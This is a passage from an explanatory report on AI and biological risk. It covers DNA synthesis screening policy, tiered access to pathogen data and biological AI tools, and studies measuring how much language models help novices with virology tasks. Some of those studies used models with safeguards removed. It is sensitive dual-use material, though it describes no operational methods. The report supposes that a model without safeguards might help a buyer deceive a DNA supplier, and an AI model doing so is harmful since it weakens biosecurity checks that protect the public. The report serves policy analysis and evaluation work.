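*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later reanalysed transcripts from the beginners' trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models advised more accurately. So lack of skill was not the only thing that held the beginners back, and the part of her argument that relies on models' mistakes gets weaker as models improve. The rest of her argument is less affected, because better advice does not give a person manual skill or build a functioning team.

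Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. This figure supports the view that the barrier is high, but it also means that helping a tiny fraction of the world's population over that barrier would multiply the number of capable people.

### Control at the physical step

Anyone who wants to cause an outbreak must obtain biological material. Controls on obtaining it apply equally to someone who learned from a textbook, a guarded chatbot or an open-weight model, and they don't limit what anyone may read. The best-developed example is the screening of synthetic DNA.

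Laboratories order custom DNA online from suppliers or print it themselves on a benchtop machine. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the usual check from a supplier's point of view. The company compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If an order looks worrying, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. These checks cost money and delay some orders, so a supplier that skips them may win the business.

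Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the years after 2002, when the chemical synthesis of a virus showed that the technology could be misused. A 2024 American framework made buying from screened suppliers a condition of federal research funding, and on 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, NSTM-6. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

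NSTM-6 applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research, directly or through another recipient. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen their orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job the screening software has not authorised. A recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

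The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require them to. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers generally. The House has a related bill, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two. An open letter of June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, also called for a legal requirement. FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

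The policy has other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, relays experts' reactions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but finds some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover all the equipment already in use or other ways of altering organisms. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part. Gammack adds that most screening checks for similarity to known threats, and AI tools can design sequences that resemble nothing in the databases.

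The geographical gap in screening may narrow without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

People who favour special handling usually want screening as well, and reply that two imperfect barriers are better than one. Suppose screening stops 90% of attempts and a model's safeguards stop half. If the barriers fail independently, only 5% of attempts get past both, compared with 10% for screening alone. But they may not fail independently, because a capable model without safeguards might help a buyer deceive a supplier, so that removing the safeguards would also weaken the screening.

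Improving screening from 90% to 95% would achieve the same reduction without requiring an AI company to refuse anyone an answer. The choice depends on which improvement is cheaper and more likely to happen. In late 2026 American law still doesn't require screening for private buyers, while an AI company can change its own model without waiting for Congress.

### What openness protects

Restricting biological information can also weaken defences against disease. On 11 January 2020, Edward Holmes in Sydney posted the genome sequence of the new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, on a public website. His colleague Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had produced it. Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish such results without permission, and other laboratories in China had already held the sequence for days. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release.

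Two days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design. They did not need a sample of the virus, because the vaccine carries genetic instructions for one viral protein and the sequence contained those instructions. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after the release. BioNTech in Germany designed its vaccine from the same public sequence, and American regulators authorised both vaccines in December. A laboratory in Berlin used the sequence to finish a diagnostic test, also without a sample.

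Nobody could have reliably listed in advance everyone who needed the SARS-CoV-2 sequence. BioNTech was then known mainly for cancer research, so an official deciding whom to trust with data on a dangerous virus might have overlooked it. Because the sequence was published openly, anyone with a useful idea could use it.

When the coronavirus genome was posted in January 2020, the virus was already spreading, so an attacker gained little from the sequence while vaccine developers gained a great deal. The balance would be different for a method of making a harmless organism dangerous, because there may be no outbreak to fight. A company could also restrict some chatbot answers without stopping scientists from posting genomes. Defenders of openness can reply that researchers increasingly read the literature with AI tools, so a model that refuses questions because they name a virus would slow them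 down during an outbreak. They have a good case against broad restrictions on virology, but the benefits of posting the genome don't show that models should freely provide every instruction for causing harm.

### Harm depends on context

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether a model can be safe or unsafe at all. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argued that harm depends on the circumstances in which someone uses an answer, and that the model usually lacks information about those circumstances. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a genuine offer or a fraudulent link. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

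In medicine, a poison-centre doctor and a poisoner may ask the same question. An attacker can also split a project into requests that each look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look to defences outside the model, where people may have more context. A DNA supplier, for instance, can ask an institution to confirm an order.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many points of the argument it replies to but rejects the general rule. Some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and choosing between them requires judgement about the particular case. Context matters most when a request has many legitimate uses and limited potential for harm. It matters less when almost nobody has a good reason to ask and a single success could kill thousands, because a provider can then refuse everyone without knowing who is asking.

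Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also counts only against relying on a model's own refusals. Verified access supplies some of the context that the model lacks, so someone could agree with them and still favour that form of special handling.

### What would change their minds

Peppin and colleagues ask for experiments with clear comparison groups, realistic tasks and published methods, and for research that traces the effect of better information through the later steps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants observers to record what working scientists can and cannot do with AI tools, and whether the tools help at more than one stage. Both would have reason to reconsider if beginners with a model repeatedly completed harmless multi-stage laboratory work that beginners with only the internet could not.

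The Stepnogorsk case suggests another test. Researchers could give two competent teams the written protocol for a harmless process developed in a distant laboratory and let only one team use a model. If that team reproduced the process quickly, without a visit from the original scientists, the historical evidence about tacit knowledge would be a much poorer guide to the present.

Confidence in physical controls should also depend on how well they work. NIST is due to test screening software and suppliers by trying to get past them. The case for relying on screening would be weaker if it often failed these tests, or if the law still didn't cover private buyers after several more years. Records from a foiled plot could also weaken the case for ordinary controls if they showed that a model had supplied something the plotters had tried and failed to get elsewhere.

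No ethical experiment can follow the whole process to an actual attack, so anyone who requires that kind of proof before accepting special handling would have to wait for a disaster. Peppin and colleagues ask instead for better evidence about each step in the process, but neither they nor Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says how large an effect would justify special handling.

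## The case for guarding a small part and leaving the rest open

Some biosecurity researchers would leave nearly all biological data and tools open to everyone and reserve a narrow, named part for people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. They would do this before anyone has measured how much AI adds to the danger. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write one such proposal, explained why in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). People have repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do, Pannu said, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even if nobody knows when they might happen. Like other arguments from uncertainty, this one is more persuasive for a narrow restriction, which does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

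The most detailed proposals cover biological data and the AI models trained on them. Pannu told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern. The proposals therefore don't settle what a chatbot should tell a doctor or a student about toxicology, although AI companies use a similar idea in their own access programmes.

### The comparison with health records

Supporters often point out that scientists already accept limits on access to medical records. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing some biological data in the same way. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) says the researchers endorsed only data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists had agreed on precautions for their new techniques.

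OpenSAFELY, a trusted research environment that holds the records of patients in England, shows how such limits work. Researchers send their analysis code to the records and never download them, and only results that pass a check can leave. It began in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so controlled access can support urgent research as well as routine studies.

The comparison with medical records shows that tiered access is workable, but it is less of a reason to adopt it for pathogen data. Patients have a right to privacy whether or not anyone plans to misuse their records, whereas the case for restricting data about a virus depends entirely on disputed estimates of risk.

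Checking what leaves the system is also harder for pathogen research than for health research. A health researcher can usually publish an average without exposing any patient, but a general finding about pathogens may itself be hazardous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports one interviewee's view that a biological AI tool is simply a condensed form of its training data. If so, a researcher who takes a trained model out of a secure environment also takes much of the protected information. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers from exporting models trained in these environments on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing secure environments are unproven for large AI training runs.

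Existing controls on health data also show the risks of restricting access. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees to decide who may see human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that these committees can take months, that some scientists find their decisions arbitrary or biased against unpopular research, and that applicants can rarely appeal.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

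In February 2026 the law professor Doni Bloomfield, Pannu and others proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels in a *Science* article, "Biological data governance in an age of AI". A companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives the details. The levels' name deliberately recalls laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. The data levels depend on what an AI model could learn from the data.

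| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity from a recognised body |
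| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and severity, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use, inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

The plan concentrates on data because they are scarce. Computing power and programming skill are widely available, but measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory, money and expertise. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies likewise expected biological AI tools to keep needing large datasets.

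Some experimental evidence supports this. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, left viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. This suggests that viral data matter, but it doesn't establish which kind matters most. The higher levels assume that the crucial kind links a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses to test. They concede that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and say the levels will need revision if models can generalise that far.

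The controls would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can take back data already on the open web. Restricting old datasets would inconvenience honest scientists while leaving existing copies in circulation. The plan therefore relies on models learning much more from future measurements than from data that is already public. The levels provide less protection the more a model can learn from that public data.

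The guarded part is small compared with biology, but not obviously small compared with virology. Read literally, BDL-1 covers new sequences from almost any animal or plant virus, including one that a crop scientist finds in a tomato field. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls it an open question whether such controls could cover only data linked to human pathogens or would have to extend much further to work.

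Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules specifying which virus families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level. A lead researcher would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally using a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board, or some of its members, would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body.

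Much of this design responds to faults in earlier American oversight. Dual-use policies have asked scientists to decide what they could "reasonably" anticipate, so different scientists can reach different answers about the same case. The NIH has both funded research and overseen it, and most of its rules bind only institutions that take its money. The Board would not fund research, and its rules would also bind private companies. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept a first version from the NIH if Congress didn't act quickly. They think the scheme can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

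Tiered access could also make some data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access for American biological data partly because the data are now in separate, incompatible collections. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, also expect shared, tiered collections to speed up research, but acknowledge that better-organised data would also be more useful to an attacker. A shared collection therefore improves security only if its access controls work.

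### Checks that rise with the tool

Carter and Butchello's framework, written for NTI in January 2026, covers finished AI tools. They drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 further experts and a workshop. The framework is informed professional judgement, since nobody has tested whether its proposed checks would stop an attacker.

In this framework, how closely a developer should check a user depends on the tool's risk level and on whether the user receives the whole model or only sends it requests through an interface. An interface lets the developer keep the files and monitor use.

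| Risk level and example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: a broad model of proteins or genomes with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: redesigns one type of virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
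| 4: learned from high-risk pathogen genomes, with new laboratory data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Above the lowest level, a developer who hosts a tool can use a check one step lighter. The lightest check confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To confirm that a user has a reason to need the tool, a developer might hold a video call or inspect government identification, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. To verify a specific project, the developer would also examine funding documents or ask a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers often go further for their riskiest orders and require a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are enough for software because it produces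 designs, not physical material.

A tool moves up the scale if it was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Developers have little help in judging this. Carter and Butchello found that people in their case studies often assessed risk ad hoc, and RAND researchers report that many institutions have no systematic way to decide what to disclose.

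The checks could also exclude scientists who should have access. New or poor institutions, particularly in the Global South, may find it harder than established universities to prove that their staff are legitimate. Carter and Butchello propose flexible criteria, with a person reviewing unusual cases. Hosting a large model also helps scientists who can't afford the computers to run it, because they can still send it requests.

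Someone has to pay for the hosting and the access checks, and small academic laboratories often lack the staff to run them. They also have little to gain from restricting access to their tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who admires the framework, points out that promotion committees have only recently begun to reward openly released software. Most would not give the same credit for a tool behind an access check, and many journals and funders require open release. Voluntary adoption will probably be patchy unless those incentives change.

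### Know your scientist

*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that providers of biological AI tools verify who their users are and watch for suspicious use, as banks must do with their customers. It argues that inspecting content is not enough, because nobody can reliably predict from a new biological sequence whether it will be harmful. Comparing sequences with known pathogens catches only those that resemble them, and knowledge of what sequences do is incomplete. A strict filter would therefore block a lot of legitimate work, while a loose one would miss new dangers. The company that hosts a tool can find out who is using it more easily than it can predict whether a sequence is harmful.

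Every user would pass through three layers of control, which Feldman and colleagues call tiers:

- In the first, a research institution vouches for the scientist and the proposed use, and the host accepts requests only from institutions it trusts. Independent researchers need a sponsor. The host also refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for a biological weapons offence.
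- In the second, software screens the tool's output and compares it with the declared purpose. A flu vaccine developer can expect to produce sequences that resemble viral proteins. The same output from someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, would prompt closer review.
- In the third, the host looks for patterns over weeks or months that don't fit the stated research. A person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

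The central claim is convincing, but the alternative also has weaknesses. Feldman and colleagues admit that a state could set up a front institution and that no access system fully solves the problem of malicious insiders. An employer's endorsement would not stop such an insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial.

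The comparison with banks also fails because biological misuse is so rare. Banks see enough fraud to learn what it looks like, but a host would have almost no real cases of misuse to learn from. Suppose 100,000 scientists use a tool, one of them intends harm, and monitoring wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if monitoring catches that person, reviewers will also have about 1,000 innocent people to investigate.

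Feldman and colleagues would let hosts share a list of excluded users, so that someone who lost access to one tool could not switch to another. They limit the list to documented violations but leave the appeals process to each host. A mistaken entry could shut a researcher out of much of the field, so the guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals in Bloomfield and colleagues' plan would be at least as necessary here.

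The two groups also differ over open-weight models. Feldman and colleagues say their framework cannot apply to a tool that anyone can download, so the tools it covers must stay on a host's computers. Bloomfield and colleagues think controlling the riskiest data could make open release safer, because people who downloaded a model would lack the data to give it dangerous abilities.

### A paper with a guarded part

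Microsoft researchers and their partners have already published a study with tiered access. The study, which appeared in *Science* in October 2025, examined how well the screening of DNA orders handles AI-designed proteins. Some of the data and code could have helped an attacker, so the researchers placed them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement.

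A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS with a name, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, including a promise not to disclose it. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

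IBBIS offers a way to get withheld details to the people who need them, which was missing in the H5N1 dispute. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, however, because one team controlled the sensitive material and agreed to guard it, and a very rich company paid. Carter and Butchello interviewed a small international organisation that was planning similar access to material from a study of DNA screening. It expected staff time and legal fees to be a serious burden. The IBBIS arrangement shows that a journal and a willing owner can make tiered publication work, but a compulsory system would have to deal with thousands of laboratories, some of them unwilling.

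### Where the tiers could fail

Any list of dangerous things goes out of date. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that list-based screening of DNA orders will probably fail to detect future AI designs. Pannu and colleagues had earlier criticized lists of organisms on similar grounds. The data levels depend instead on what a model could learn, but the Board would have to turn them into lists of virus families and data types so that scientists could apply them consistently. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the Board revise its rules regularly, which would help only if the Board kept pace with the technology.

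Revision is most urgent during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but the same Virginia academic doubts, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), that officials could do this in time. In January 2020 nobody knew that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic. Its genome would apparently have counted as BDL-1 data, and early studies of how it entered human cells might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Vaccine developers were choosing their designs before a panel would have had clear grounds for an exception. The Board could reduce the delay by deciding in advance that restrictions lapse as soon as a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of disease, but a false alarm would then irreversibly release some sensitive data.

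The people who set the levels may also favor particular interests. Scientists who judge their colleagues' work may be lenient, and a funding agency may protect research it has paid for. An independent Board avoids the second problem, but it would still have to recruit from a small field in which many experts either produce the data or have built careers on warning about it. Scientists could also face political pressure. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some might hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A government that wanted to stop research on a controversial virus could use a register of everyone who studies it. Publishing the reasons for decisions and allowing independent appeals would make abuse easier to expose, but the register would still exist.

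Finally, marking data as dangerous shows people where to look, an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Aveggio and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests of biological AI tools. Detailed rankings of what each tool can do would help developers, but they could also be a "blueprint" for someone choosing a tool to misuse. The researchers would publish general scores and show the sensitive results only to vetted people.

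That solution is harder to apply to the data levels. Scientists can obey a rule only if they know what it covers, and Bloomfield and colleagues want rules clear enough to leave little room for local judgement. But the more precisely the Board names the data that belong in BDL-4, the more it tells an attacker about which older, unrestricted datasets are worth finding. If it instead published broad categories and settled the details privately with each laboratory, researchers would have to start projects without knowing which restrictions would apply.

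## Whether a model helps a novice more than the internet does

Most plans for guarding biological data would take effect before anyone knows how much AI adds to the danger. Experiments can answer part of that question by measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers give two groups the same task. One group can use the internet and a model, and the other can use only the internet. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, and the graders don't know who had the model, a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

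Researchers can express how much more a model helps than the internet as a difference between success rates or as a ratio. If 10 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 in 100 succeed with a model, the model adds 5 percentage points, or multiplies the success rate by 1.5. Ratios can look dramatic when success is rare, since going from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 is a tripling. Such a change could still matter if each success were a catastrophe, but a trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss it.

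Few studies come close to this design. Tests of what models know provide the weakest evidence, and they usually involve no novices. Planning exercises provide somewhat better evidence, problems that people solve on a computer are better still, and laboratory trials are the best.

### Tests of what models know

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that SecureBio developed with academic partners. A typical question describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong, and the test-taker must work out why. The developers wanted to test practical knowledge that is hard to find with a web search, and they left out explicitly hazardous material.

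According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The leading models of spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43.8% and 37.6%. The Hindustan Times later reported that the newest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

An expert score of 22% seems low, and the marking explains much of it. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the same test, each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the answer must identify every true one. If a question has seven statements and an expert judges each correctly 80% of the time, the expert will get the whole question right only about 21% of the time (0.8^7). Raising the accuracy on single statements to 89% raises the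 score to 44%. Real questions vary in length and their statements aren't independent, but the format still magnifies differences, so a model that doubles the experts' score may be only modestly better at judging each statement.

The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, although in a real laboratory they would have asked a colleague.

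Scores from different reports are hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, counts 279 questions in the full test instead of 322, and uses only the 107 that don't need images. It also reports that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on a companion test about human pathogens, so evaluators can no longer learn much from that test about which of them is more capable.

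The main weakness of all these tests is that nobody uses the model to do anything. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. In the medical trial it describes, nearly 1,300 people read scenarios written by doctors and had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do about it. Those with a chatbot decided no better than those who used web searches or their own judgement, even though such models do very well on medical exams. They often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, and its replies mixed good advice with bad.

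### Written plans

Planning exercises compare people who use a model with a group that doesn't. Early exercises by RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit from using a model. In OpenAI's exercise, the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 among people with biology doctorates and by only 0.25 among students, so the slight apparent benefit went mostly to people who already knew the subject. RAND's participants used public models that refused some requests, while OpenAI's used a research version with fewer restrictions.

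Newer models did better in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. People with the Claude 4 models, and especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

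The post does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference could be luck. Reducing the number of critical errors also doesn't make a plan workable if any one of those left would ruin the project. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a similar exercise with PhD-level biologists and reported the results in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with access to a model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable. This is evidence that a model can improve the written work of skilled people, whom most other studies leave out.

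Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in December 2025 that major models could reliably produce protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times. AISI also found that novices with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one task of this kind as novices with only the internet. It checked feasibility in a laboratory.

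Showing that a protocol works in a laboratory is stronger evidence than a high mark from a panel, because a laboratory test can expose a mistake that a reader would miss. But a protocol that works for trained staff may not work for the novice who wrote it. Production at the Stepnogorsk factory took five years even with the designers' own protocols. AISI has also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but this counts as uplift only if similar people fail without the model.

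### Problems on a computer

Some biological work, such as designing a piece of DNA, can be done entirely on a computer. Study participants who do this work are performing the real task, so their results need less interpretation than a score for a plan.

Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of such problems and knowledge questions. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems. They usually did one problem each, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added halfway through.

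Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with a model divided by the odds without one. The share of right answers increased roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with models still got most of the questions wrong.

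The benefit varied greatly between tasks, as some of the average scores (out of 100) show:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2 | 53.4 |

The last row is the exception, because having a model gave no benefit. Everyone who attempted that problem received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this meant people mainly had to read, not search for information. If so, much of the models' help elsewhere came from finding and assembling published knowledge. This fits what Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that typing one question and getting a synthesis is starkly different from searching for the pieces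 and probably failing. But the result for the long problem is less reliable than the others, because some models refused to help with it and the organisers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

Novices with models beat the experts' average on the virology and human pathogen tests, but the experts did better on a molecular biology test. The models alone often beat the novices using them. When different models gave different answers, about half of the novices expressed uncertainty, and they evidently didn't always choose the right one. Novices with models were also overconfident, and were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. Acting on a wrong answer with that much confidence could waste weeks in a laboratory.

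Ten people supplied most of the written answers, so the overall result depends heavily on a small group. The participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found some of the questions online. These problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in DNA design, and the study is good evidence that models from mid-2025 helped novices with this kind of work.

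Automation could make computer work more important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a set of tests in which every AI agent (a model that can carry out several steps and use software) beat the median expert at three computer tasks, including DNA design and writing instructions for laboratory machines. In three follow-up experiments, a robot assembled DNA using instructions written by a small OpenAI model. A novice with such a robot would need less manual skill, but someone would still have to buy it, load it and notice when it goes wrong.

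### Novices in the laboratory

Early laboratory studies were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people doing basic procedures and saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than people thought, though the procedures may have been too easy to test this.

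*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recruited ten staff members of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. They had to make harmless bacteria produce a test molecule. Some had only the internet, and the others also had OpenAI's o1 model. The results tended to favor the group with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

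Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the trial that most of the debate now refers to. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using large language models, and then 77 were randomly assigned to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Those in the model group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

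The tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants first took a test of basic measuring skill. They then began the core sequence, in which they had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure genetic material. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

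Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference means very little, because two more successes in the model group would have reversed it.

The results for models were slightly better on individual tasks. In cell growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without (*P* = 0.059, just outside the usual limit for statistical significance), and did so about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, which suggests that people with models got further even though few finished.

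### What the interval allows

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance would multiply success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple lies in that range.

If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, a multiple of 1.42 would raise the figure to about 28%. The interval would put it anywhere from 15% to 52%, so the trial is compatible with AI models slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success. A hindrance is quite possible, because a confident wrong answer can mislead a beginner. The same analysis gave a probability of 85.5% that the models helped at least a little.

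The estimate for the whole core sequence was similar, at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The combined analysis does not predict that the benefit grows over several tasks, as it would if the gains multiplied (three successive gains of 1.42 would multiply success by almost 2.9). This may be because the same capable people tend to succeed at every task.

A simple comparison of the nine people who finished gives a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end is the same as that of the estimate for a typical task, but this is a coincidence. The 5.2% and 6.6% do not prove that models are no help, because this wider interval allows anything from a severe loss to a large gain.

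The trial had so little precision because the tasks proved much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

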